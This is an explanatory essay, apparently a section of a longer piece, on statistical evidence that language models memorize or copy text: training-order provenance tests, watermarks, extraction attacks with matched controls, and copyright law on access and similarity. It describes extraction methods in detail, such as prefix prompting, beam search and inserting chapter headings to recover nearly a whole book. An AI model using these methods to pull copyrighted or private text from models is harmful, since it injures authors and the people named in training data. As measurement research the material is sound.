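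Questions that are very easy to predict don't affect the false positive rate, since every shuffle contains the same questions. But the test is invalid if the benchmark's creators sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, because any model might then assign a higher probability to the published order. The test can also miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

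### The order of a training run

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) applies the idea to an entire training run. Say Alice has trained a model and suspects that Bob's model is a modified copy. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model retains more of the data from late in training. If Bob's model gives higher probabilities to examples that came later in Alice's training run, it probably derives from hers. Alice's order has no effect on an independently trained model, even one trained on the same texts.

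*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) explains where the trace comes from. When researchers inserted a new text into the training of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, the text's average surprisal dropped from about 2.74 to 2.48 nats per token within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. Older examples therefore leave fainter traces, like the erased layers of writing on a palimpsest, or reused parchment.

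The test computes the rank correlation between the examples' positions in Alice's training order and their log-probabilities under Bob's model. Some examples are more predictable than others, so subtracting each one's log-probability under an unrelated model removes much of the noise.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but the samples are large enough to make even small correlations significant. A correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.16 over 10,000 examples and about 10⁻²³ over a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, using 100,000 tokens of training data for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. All but six had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. One widely used Pythia model was apparently mislabeled. It had supposedly trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the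 order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Bob can escape detection by training the copy further, though in three of the weakest cases this made the model much worse. Alice also has to know her training order, and someone else can check her result only if she discloses at least part of that order.

When Alice has only text from Bob, she can count how many eight-token sequences in it match each batch of her training data, then check whether later batches have more matches. For Pythia, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text and 0.0003 with 19 million, so a single essay is far too short for this test.

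The other test needs much less text but more computing. Alice repeats the last part of her training with the data in new random orders, then checks whether Bob's text is more probable under her original model than under the retrained ones. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001. That result is promising but unstable, since a quarter of the trials gave p-values above 0.06. The p-values are also approximate because the comparison used only two retrained models. In experiments on much smaller models, the test stopped working after Bob trained the copy on extra data equal to 1% of the original run.

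### How much did a person write?

A positive watermark test shows that a particular scheme probably influenced the text. It can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude "heavily edited", in Anthropic's words. If Claude translates a person's essay, the result carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases drafted by people could pick up the mark in the same way. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected.

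The number of green tokens gives some information about how much of the wording came from the model. In the OPT test, about 80% of a marked text's tokens were green. If each token of our 200-token text had an 80% chance of being green, a count of exactly 130 would be about 20 times less probable than if nobody had used the watermark. The p-value of 1 in 100,000 is still strong evidence against the null hypothesis, but the text doesn't look like ordinary output from the watermarked model either.

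If the model chose half of the tokens and a person chose the other half, the average chance of green is 65%, and a count of 130 is about 9,300 times as probable as it would be without the watermark. But a text written entirely by the model could also be 65% green if its subject was predictable or if someone later paraphrased part of it. The count doesn't distinguish these cases or show who supplied the ideas.

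The training-order tests leave the same question open. If Bob's text depends on the order of Alice's training data, a model derived from hers probably helped to produce it, but Bob may still have written a detailed outline or chosen the best of 50 drafts. A negative result is even weaker evidence that a human wrote the text, because the text may have come from an unmarked model or from one whose key the tester doesn't have.

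## Extraction attacks as evidence of memorization

Tests based on canaries and training orders have a clean baseline because someone randomized the canaries or the order before training. Most novels, news articles and web pages have no such baseline, so to show that a model has memorized one of them, researchers usually try to make the model reproduce it. They call this an extraction attack.

Extraction is narrower than memorization, because the model must produce the training text and not just give it a suspiciously high probability. A verbatim match is strong evidence of both only if a model that writes fluent English but never saw the passage would be unlikely to produce it. It isn't enough that random typing would almost never produce the same 50 tokens. Extraction methods have gradually become better at estimating how likely a match would be from a model that never saw the passage.

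### Perplexity and compressed size

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) sampled text from a model and searched the samples for passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Cooper and colleagues recount that the simplest version of this search gave many false positives, including sequences anyone could continue, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and repetitions of a phrase, such as "I love you".

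Carlini and colleagues therefore compared the model's likelihood with a second measure of predictability, and kept only samples that were much more likely than expected from the second measure. One such measure was the likelihood under a smaller language model. Another was the text's compressed size under zlib, a standard program that compresses files mainly by finding repeated strings. Zlib reduces "I love you." written 100 times from 1,200 characters to a few dozen bytes, but it reduces ordinary prose of that length only by about half. If both texts are almost perfectly predictable to a model, repetition explains this only for the first.

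Compressed size is a crude baseline because zlib has no information about English grammar or standard contracts. A routine lease clause can therefore look as suspicious as a memorized diary entry. A smaller language model is a better baseline for routine prose, but it may have memorized the same text.

### From a yes or no to a probability

Most later studies start with texts known to be in the training data. The usual method, discoverable extraction, has four steps:

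1. Take a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long.
2. Give the model the first half, the prefix, as a prompt.
3. Let the model continue by greedy decoding.
4. Count the passage as extracted if the continuation exactly matches the second half, the suffix.

Discoverable extraction with greedy decoding checks only one continuation, so it can miss text that the model often reproduces. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Under top-k sampling, Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation, which differs slightly from the book, has a probability of 14.8%, and the exact text has a probability of 14.3%. Discoverable extraction would count the passage as not extracted, even though the model generates it exactly about one time in seven under top-k sampling.

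Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Memorization in Language Models via Probabilistic Extraction*, replaced the yes or no with the probability p that the model writes the exact suffix after the prefix. The product rule gives p directly, so nobody has to generate any text. If a user runs the same prompt n times, each try fails with probability 1 − p, and therefore

P(at least one exact copy) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

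For small p, it takes about 3/p tries to have a 95% chance of success.

Even a small p requires the model to predict nearly every token well. If each token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5%, and it takes about 580 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the suffix. For a famous sentence about "careless people" in *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B has a p of 35%, which requires an average of nearly 98% per token, and seven tries are enough to reach the same 95% chance. For Phi 4, a smaller model trained mostly on synthetic text, p is about 1.6%, and it takes around 185 tries.

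### Whole books

The figures for that sentence come from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders can calculate p exactly. The study tested 50 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that some developers used as training data. It moved through each book ten characters at a time, using 50 tokens as the prompt and calculating p for the next 50.

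The table shows how much of a book the model can reproduce in 50-token pieces with at least the stated probability:

| Model | Book | p of at least 50% | p of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 43.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 4.4% | 25.5% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.1% | 0.4% |

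Most models had memorized little of most books, so an average extraction rate is almost useless for judging how much of a particular book a model memorized. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Starting from only the first line, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly the whole book. They used beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several of the most probable partial continuations at each step. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so they inserted the next chapter heading each time. Apart from these headings, each prompt contained only the model's own earlier output once the first line had dropped out. The result had a word-level similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

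It is clear without a statistical test that Llama 3.1 70B memorized *Harry Potter*, but less extreme cases are harder to judge. The 2025 study counted a suffix as extracted only if its probability, p, was at least 0.01%. This limit was deliberately cautious, and the study did not settle how small p could be before it stopped being evidence of memorization.

### Matched controls

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026), Cooper and colleagues proposed setting the limit with matched controls, which are texts known not to have been in the training data. The model can't have memorized them, so any probability it gives them reflects general predictability. The controls should match the tested text in kind of source, format and length, and the researcher must fix the scoring procedure before seeing any scores.

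If there are N controls, the test computes

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the text) / (N + 1)

This is called a conformal p-value. If the tested text was not in the training data and came from the same population as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, so it has a K / (N + 1) chance of ranking in the top K, whatever the distribution of scores. The same reasoning applies to canaries, which use random strings instead of real texts.

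With 5,000 controls, a text that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1 in 5,001, or 0.02%, no matter how large the gap. Only more controls can make the p-value smaller. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, a text must outscore the fifth-highest control.

Like the false positive rate of a watermark, this rate is an average, here over all the sets of controls a researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls, the actual rate is above the 0.1% target for 44% of sets, but no higher than 0.18% for 95% of all sets. The rate also applies to each tested text separately. A Bonferroni correction would need about five million controls to keep the chance of any false claim among 5,000 texts below 0.1%.

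### "Repeat after me"

Controls can expose an extraction method that doesn't work. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model, to repeat passages included in the prompt word for word. It reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training. Because the prompt supplied the text, the matches are not evidence of memorization.

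Carlini and colleagues noticed this problem in 2021 and avoided it by using only short prompts. Matched controls make that restriction unnecessary, because anything that helps the model reproduce other texts as much as training texts also raises the score a text must exceed.

The same problem can occur in less obvious forms. One published method searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt has fewer tokens. Using a slightly modified version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. That prompt contained several of the remark's words. The model may well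 have memorized the Gretzky line, but passing this test doesn't show that it did.

### Ten tokens or fifty

Cooper and colleagues then tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages that were in the data and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024, after the data ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and they checked whether greedy decoding gave the exact next 10 or 50 tokens:

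| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor, from the controls | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Ratio | 4.1 | 18.5 |

At 10 tokens, the floor is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. A 10-token match is therefore fairly weak evidence of memorization, though this figure doesn't identify which matches were memorized. The model reproduced far fewer of the longer suffixes, but each match was much stronger evidence. Only one of the 5,000 controls matched at 50 tokens, and it turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff.

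Using the probability p instead of a greedy match lets the researcher choose the false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needs a p above 95% to count as memorized, because a few of the controls are almost that predictable. A 50-token suffix needs a p of only about 9 in a million. A 50-token suffix that the model would write once in 100,000 tries is therefore evidence of memorization, even though a 10-token suffix that it would write nine times in ten is not. After subtracting the false positive rate, 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes and 1.06% of the 10-token suffixes counted as memorized.

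### When 10⁻¹⁶ is a high probability

For books, the probabilities that count as evidence are much smaller. Cooper and colleagues paired four books in Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors, published after the training cutoff. They scored overlapping 50-token pieces throughout each book. The threshold for each pair was the score of the most probable piece of the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten, after they had removed quotations from older works. For Llama 3.1 70B, the results were:

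| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Share of book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

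Suppose a 50-token piece of *The Da Vinci Code* has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Nobody will ever see the model produce it by sampling, but it is at least 100,000 times as probable as any piece of new prose in the control, a comparable thriller by the same author. Fifty tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 10 would have a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰. On average, the model gives each token in the *Da Vinci Code* piece a probability of about 48%, compared with at most 38% in the most probable piece of the control.

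The model writes the piece with probability 10⁻¹⁶. Whether this is evidence of memorization depends on how often a piece the model had not memorized would score that high. No piece in *The Secret of Secrets* scored that high.

*Killer Instinct* has only one piece above its threshold, which is weak evidence of memorization. If the model had memorized neither book in a pair and found both equally predictable, either book would be about equally likely to contain the highest-scoring piece. Two-thirds of a novel scoring above the threshold is much stronger evidence.

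Most of the memorized text would almost never appear in the model's output. A piece with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of appearing. At a thousand tries per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 tries, a user could expect to get 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% allowing up to five token edits per piece. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractably memorized" for text that clears the threshold and can be produced within a realistic number of tries.

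Beam search can be more efficient than random sampling. One form of it used about as much computation as 20 samples and recovered some pieces of the novel that sampling would probably not have found in 100,000 tries. These pieces made up 1.8% of the novel.

### Completing text the model never saw

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu et al., 2025) and *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) question whether extraction is reliable evidence of memorization. According to Cooper and colleagues, both papers argue that a verbatim completion doesn't prove a text was in the training data, because models can also complete real texts they weren't trained on.

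Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates of training texts from the passages it treated as unseen. If we delete one copy of a sentence in the US Constitution from the training data, many others will remain, perhaps with different punctuation. A model that then completes the sentence has memorized it from another copy. This explanation is plausible, but Cooper and colleagues did not repeat either experiment without the near-duplicates, so they haven't shown that it accounts for all of the completions.

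The disagreement is partly about what it means for a text to be in the training data. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on a pirated file of her book. Extracting a famous paragraph doesn't settle this, because the model could have learned it from reviews that quoted it. The near-duplicate reply supports the skeptics here. But if she wants to know whether the model has stored her wording, it doesn't matter which copy the wording came from.

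Matched controls are a stronger reply to the objection that a model can complete unseen passages because they are predictable. If it can, it should also complete some of the controls, which raises the threshold for inferring memorization. This happened with 10-token suffixes, but at 50 tokens it didn't happen with any Wikipedia control that was really new.

### Prior-aware memorization

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, are closer to the skeptics. If a model continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", the training data may contain that exact sentence, but "John Doe" is also a common placeholder name. They therefore count a sequence as memorized only if it meets two conditions:

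P(suffix | prefix) > m and P(suffix | prefix) / P(suffix) > n

The first condition requires that the model be reasonably likely to produce the suffix after its own prefix. The second requires that the suffix be much more likely after that prefix than after others. Tiwari and colleagues estimate P(suffix) by averaging the suffix's probability after 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If a suffix has a probability of 50% after its own prefix and 10% on average, the ratio is only 5, but if the average is 0.01%, the ratio is 5,000.

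The most direct test, called counterfactual memorization, would be to train one model with the sequence and another without it, then compare their predictions. This takes far too much compute for large models. Tiwari and colleagues ran the test for 50 sequences on a small version of GPT-2 and found a correlation of 0.71 with their ratio.

They then applied both conditions to Llama and OPT models. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second, which suggests that their suffixes were statistically common. The 90% figure comes from four-token names, many of them those of politicians, celebrities and countries. "Special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" had a ratio of 3.0, while "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358. More surprisingly, about 40% of the sequences in another set failed, even though they had 50-token suffixes and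 each full sequence occurred only once in the training data.

The model may have memorized the suffixes despite these figures. A model trained on thousands of copies of a software license might produce its clauses after many different prefixes. That would raise P(suffix) and lower the ratio, even though the model had memorized the license. Tiwari and colleagues found signs of this effect when they compared the ratio with counterfactual memorization, as the ratio leveled off for the most strongly memorized sequences. A test that compared the license with newly written legal text would probably classify it as memorized.

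The prior-aware test is more useful for deciding whether a suffix is tied to one particular prefix, as a private address might be tied to a person's name. But its result depends on the choice of n. Tiwari and colleagues set n using texts that are easy for models to predict, and this method doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate.

### The monkey at a typewriter

Some people dismiss extraction results by comparing a language model to a monkey that hits keys at random and would eventually type the complete works of Shakespeare, an image that goes back to Borel in 1913. A model also chooses tokens partly at random and can in principle write anything, so they argue that a model that reproduces a novel may have done so by chance.

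Random typing is too weak a baseline, because a language model is more likely than a random typist to produce any given readable sentence. A fairer version of the defense replaces the monkey with a fluent writer who has never read the book.

Judging by the control book for *The Da Vinci Code*, such a writer would produce any given 50-token piece with a probability of at most 10⁻²¹. The probability of a lucky match in 100,000 tries is therefore at most 10⁻¹⁶. Even with 100,000 tries for each of a million pieces, the probability of getting at least one lucky match is at most 10⁻¹⁰. A defendant therefore can't credibly attribute matches of this length to luck, even if the plaintiff prompted the model many times.

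The defense is much stronger for short passages. If a user tests 100 ten-token passages from new Wikipedia entries, OLMo 2 32B should complete about two of them exactly. Someone who reports only those two could make the model appear to have memorized an article it wasn't trained on.

The defense is also partly right about what users will see, since most of the text memorized from *The Da Vinci Code* is too improbable to appear in practice. But this is a reason to doubt that the model will leak the text, not that it has memorized it.

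### Imperfect controls

If a control contains text that was in the training data, it may score very high and raise the threshold, so the test misses real memorization. Cooper and colleagues found twelve such controls among their 5,000 Wikipedia passages. At the strictest false positive rate, removing those twelve raised the measured rate of memorization from 0.44% to 3.06%.

One contaminated passage can ruin a comparison between books, because the highest-scoring control passage sets the threshold. For instance, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. Cooper and colleagues used Claude to search the web for the sources of high-scoring passages, and had a person check each one before removing it. The check matters because removing a high-scoring control can only make memorization easier to claim, and removing a passage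 that was really new would make the threshold too low.

The second problem is mismatched controls, which are less predictable than the tested text for reasons unrelated to memorization and so produce false claims of memorization. For example, the web is full of summaries and discussions of *The Hunger Games*, so a model may have learned much more about its plot and characters than about those of a book published after the model's training. That could make the older book's sentences more predictable even if the model memorized none of their wording.

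A small advantage of this kind adds up over 50 tokens. If the older book is easier to predict by 0.23 nats per token, its 50-token pieces will be about 100,000 times as probable. This could account for pieces just above a threshold, but not for the 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* whose probability is at least 100,000 times the threshold. To account for the pieces of *The Da Vinci Code* that a user could get within 100,000 tries, the advantage would have to be at least 0.76 nats per token throughout each piece.

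A single control book also can't show how much the highest score varies across unseen books. Overlapping pieces of the same novel are not independent samples, so the comparison gives no false positive rate. The four thresholds differ by a factor of up to a million. Cooper and colleagues sensibly also applied the strictest, 10⁻²¹, to all the books.

Some texts have no closely matched controls. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so researchers would have to compare the existing ones with other mysteries or general English prose. They could still make a claim about memorization, but only relative to that less similar baseline.

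### When extraction fails

Llama 3.1 was trained on *Killer Instinct* and Pythia 12B on *Harry Potter*, yet these tests found almost no memorization in either case. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a text was absent from the training data. It is also limited evidence that the model hasn't memorized the text, since another prompt or decoding method might succeed. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prompts for *Harry Potter* from 50 to 100 tokens, the probability of extraction often rose well above 90%.

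Requiring an exact match also misses some memorization. In their work on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues found passages whose exact text had a probability of zero under top-k sampling, but whose close variants had a combined probability of over 85%. Counting close variants raised the share of Wikipedia passages extracted from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%.

In the Wikipedia test, a pass is much stronger evidence that a passage was in the training data than a failure is that it wasn't. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 2.7% of the 50-token training suffixes passed, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of around 27 in favor of training membership. A failure has a ratio of 0.97. If the odds were even before the test, a pass would raise the probability that the model had trained on the passage to about 96%, while a failure would lower it only to 49%.

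## When a match between two texts shows copying

People who suspect copying often have only two texts, a model's output and an earlier work that resembles it. They can't see the probability the model gave the passage, and the developer may not say what was in the training data. Three hypotheses could explain the resemblance:

- **Copying:** the later text took its wording from the earlier one, perhaps through a model that had memorized it.
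- **A common source:** both texts took the wording from a third.
- **Coincidence:** whoever or whatever produced the later text arrived at the same words independently.

US courts use nearly the same list. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), a dispute over a Bee Gees song, the appeal court wrote that similarity must practically rule out "independent creation, coincidence and prior common source" before it can stand in for evidence that the defendant knew the earlier work. Cronin reproduces the opinion with a commentary.

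### Why shared mistakes count for more

How strongly a shared detail suggests copying depends on how much more likely a copyist is to include it than an independent writer. If two biographies both say that Darwin was born in 1809, the likelihood ratio is about 1, because any competent biographer would give that date. Even a hundred shared correct dates would add almost no evidence of copying. Suppose both say 1808. If one independent biographer in 1,000 makes that mistake, and a copyist repeats it nine times in ten, the ratio is 900 in favor of copying.

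Shared arbitrary details can be evidence of copying, just as shared mistakes can. Two tutorials on the same subject will cover the same steps, but there is no reason for them to share an invented customer name. But some mistakes, such as spelling "accommodate" with one m, are weak evidence because many people make them.

The judges in *Selle* said that striking similarity depends on how unusual the shared passages are, not just on how many notes are identical. One of their examples was an error that appears in both works. In *George T. Bisel Co. v. Welsh*, a dispute over legal digests, the court thought it improbable that even the same author, working afresh, would make the same mistakes in volumes compiled years apart. It presumed copying unless there was clear evidence to the contrary.

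A publisher can also plant a mistake, such as an invented street on a map. Like a canary or a watermark, the mistake is a specification fixed in advance.

### Eight misprints

Suppose a guidebook from 1990 contains eight misprints, and a web page written by a model contains the same eight. If a writer who wasn't copying had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one, and the errors were independent, the probability of making all eight would be (10⁻³)⁸ = 10⁻²⁴.

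This figure may need correcting. If the guidebook has 20 misprints and the web page shares eight of them, there are 125,970 sets of eight that could have matched, so the probability of a chance match rises to about 10⁻¹⁹. If four of the original eight come from one habit, such as always misspelling the same word, they count as a single coincidence, and the probability is 10⁻¹⁵. Both probabilities are still far too small for coincidence to be a plausible explanation.

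But 10⁻²⁴ is the probability under coincidence only. Suppose the 1990 guide borrowed from a guide published in 1950, and the web page may have followed either. Let a copyist repeat each misprint with a probability of 90%. The result depends on how many of the eight misprints are also in the 1950 guide:

| Misprints also in the 1950 guide | Probability of all eight if the page followed the 1950 guide | Probability if it followed the 1990 guide | Likelihood ratio for the 1990 guide |
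|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.43 | 7 × 10⁸ |
| 0 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.43 | 4 × 10²³ |

If all eight misprints go back to 1950, they are no evidence that the page copied the 1990 guide. Only misprints that began in the 1990 guide can distinguish the two sources.

The absence of mistakes is also evidence. Suppose the 1990 guide repeats the eight old misprints and adds 12 of its own, none of which appear on the web page. The probability that someone copying the 1990 guide would have corrected all 12 is only 10⁻¹², whereas someone following the 1950 guide would never have seen them. The evidence then favors the common source over copying from the 1990 guide by about a trillion to one.

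A chatbot can be the common source. If two students cite the same nonexistent article, they almost certainly didn't invent it separately. But if a chatbot includes that reference in 5% of its answers, both students may have got it from the chatbot without seeing each other's work.

A common source can also defeat a copyright claim. *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism* explains that if both parties copied a third work, the defendant did not take the plaintiff's original expression. GW Law describes a song case in which the majority thought both parties had used a source in the public domain. The judges also considered the defendant, a prolific and successful musician, unlikely to plagiarize, which is a reason to think copying improbable before comparing the songs.

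### Overlap in ordinary use

The rate of coincidental matches is harder to estimate for ordinary phrases. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) used human writing as a baseline in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave 3,696 ordinary prompts to 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The prompts covered 15 tasks, such as writing a travel blog post or a tutorial.

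They then searched for each response's wording in ten terabytes of web text, which stood in for the undisclosed training data. Their overlap rate is the share of a text's characters that fall within an exact match of at least 50 characters, discounting wording from the prompt. The human texts were stories and explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. People posted all of them after the models' training cutoffs, and none were in the web text.

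The average overlap rate ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Explanatory writing had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and encyclopedia entries averaged over 27%. The median for people was zero on all three kinds of text, compared with medians as high as 7.5% for the models.

This gap doesn't show that the models had memorized all the matching text. Fifty characters are only about ten tokens, and new Wikipedia passages also produced chance matches of that length. Some matches were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which the models may simply use more often than people do. Others, including a fragment about the frequency of microwaves, appeared on only a handful of web pages.

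A second comparison helps separate the two explanations. Aerni and colleagues asked the models for news articles about real events from before and after the training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The later events work much like matched controls, because overlap on them can come only from stock phrases and older articles. The difference suggests that nearly half of the overlap on earlier events comes from memorized reports.

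Almost every response contained a match of 30 characters, but only about 2.5% contained one of 100 characters and 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Instructions to avoid existing text cut the average overlap of Meta's Llama models from about 16% to 6%, but the models tested still sometimes produced matches of 600 to 700 characters.

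The film reviews used as the human baseline had a median overlap of zero but an average above 7%, because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other sites. The comparison therefore probably understates the difference between models and people who write their own text.

### Whole chapters from commercial models

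Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, looked for much longer matches in four commercial models. They compared the models' output with the text of 13 books, since they had neither the models' probabilities nor their training data. They chose most of the books because an open model had memorized them. Their program found identical runs of words, joined runs separated by small gaps, and discarded any block with fewer than 100 matching words.

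The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest block, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The settings differed between models, so these results can't be used to rank them. Most tests on other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, but Claude also reproduced over 94% of three more books, two of them in the public domain.

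A long enough match can rule out coincidence even when the probabilities of its words are unknown. Suppose a model that had not memorized a book could still guess each next word correctly half the time, and that a passage counts as a match if at least 90% of its words are right. If the guesses are independent, a given 100-word passage will match with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. If the model could guess 80% of the words, which is very generous for new prose, the probability would be 0.6%. The strength of a 100-word match as evidence therefore depends heavily on how predictable the book is. For a 9,070-word passage, the probability is about 10⁻¹⁴⁶ even if the model could guess 80% of the words.

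Ahmed and colleagues also tested the four models on a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended, and none could continue even its opening. We would expect this without memorization, but the models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel included in a common training collection. One new novel is a weak baseline, and the length of the matches is much stronger evidence of copying.

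Their rule also excluded text that only resembled a book. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones*, but none of its wording met the standard. As with extraction from open models, even a very long match can't show which copy of a book the model was trained on.

### Access and similarity in US law

In the United States, a test from *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946) requires a copyright owner to prove that the defendant copied the work and took enough protected expression for the copying to be improper. Independent creation defeats the claim of copying, even if the two works are identical. As Buccafusco puts it, a later work infringes only if it is at least partly a copy.

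Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts infer copying from similarity and from access, meaning an opportunity to see or hear the earlier work. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires that opportunity to be reasonable and says that "a bare possibility will not suffice".

Ronald Selle had little evidence that the Bee Gees could have heard his song. He had played it two or three times around Chicago and sent it to 11 companies, eight of which returned it. The Bee Gees had a tape of themselves working out their tune in a French studio. Selle's expert found that 24 of the 34 notes in the first eight bars of his song matched theirs in pitch and position, and testified that the songs could not have been written independently. The jury agreed with Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the appeal court upheld the judge's decision.

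The expert, a professor with mainly classical experience, had never compared two popular songs. So he had little basis for judging how often popular songs share that many notes by coincidence or because they follow the same conventions.

The opinion also suggests that similarity must always be accompanied by other evidence of access. Cronin notes that other courts and scholars have criticized this view as too restrictive. The requirement is reasonable for a short tune, but a 9,070-word match would be overwhelming evidence of access by itself. In a 1997 case quoted in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (Chiba-Okabe, 2024), the same court later wrote that a similarity so close that it is unlikely to be an accident "is evidence of access".

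Courts have also disagreed about the inverse ratio rule, which says that strong evidence of access reduces the similarity a plaintiff needs to show, and vice versa. The Ninth Circuit abandoned it in 2020 in a case about Led Zeppelin. Critics argue that access only makes copying possible, so better evidence of access can't make copying more likely. Balganesh and Menell defend the rule as "analytically sound" but concede that it has confused courts.

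Chiba-Okabe proves a version of the rule that applies only to whether copying took place, and not to whether it was improper. Since nobody can copy a work without access to it:

P(copying) = P(copying | access and similarity) × P(access | all the evidence)

Suppose a civil court requires a probability above 50%. If the first factor, which depends on similarity, is 60% and the second, which depends on access, is 90%, their product is 54% and the plaintiff succeeds. If weaker evidence of access lowers the second factor to 60%, the product is 36%, and the plaintiff needs enough similarity to raise the first factor above about 83%. The critics are right only when access is already certain, because more evidence of it then adds nothing.

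The earlier text may often be in a language model's training data, because developers train these models on so much of the web. Chiba-Okabe argues that using a model is itself evidence of access to the earlier work. This makes independent creation harder to argue, even for a user who has never heard of that work. The dispute is then mostly about the similarities and whether stock phrases or a common source explain them.

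One proposed safeguard, near access-freeness, limits how much access to a work can affect a model's output. No output may be more than γ times as probable from the model as from a version that never had access to the work. The output can therefore raise the odds that the model had access by at most a factor of γ. If γ is 2 and the odds were even beforehand, the probability of access can't rise above 67%, however close the match. Chiba-Okabe doubts that this is a good defense, partly because it works by making access harder to detect. The safeguard also helps little when access was already probable.

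In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues propose testing the model instead of a single output. In their test for access, a coin toss decides whether the developer trains with or without the work, and an accuser has to tell from the finished model whether the work was used. A good accuser has a high detection rate and a low false positive rate. In their test for similarity, the accuser tries to reconstruct the work from the model. They show that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still fail such tests. But measuring the error rates directly is rarely practical for a large model because, as with counterfactual memorization, it requires training many models.

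### Does the model contain a copy?

Whether a model contains a copy of a text is a separate question from whether its output is a copy. This matters because a copy inside a model could infringe even if nobody ever retrieved it, and every download of an open model would make another copy.

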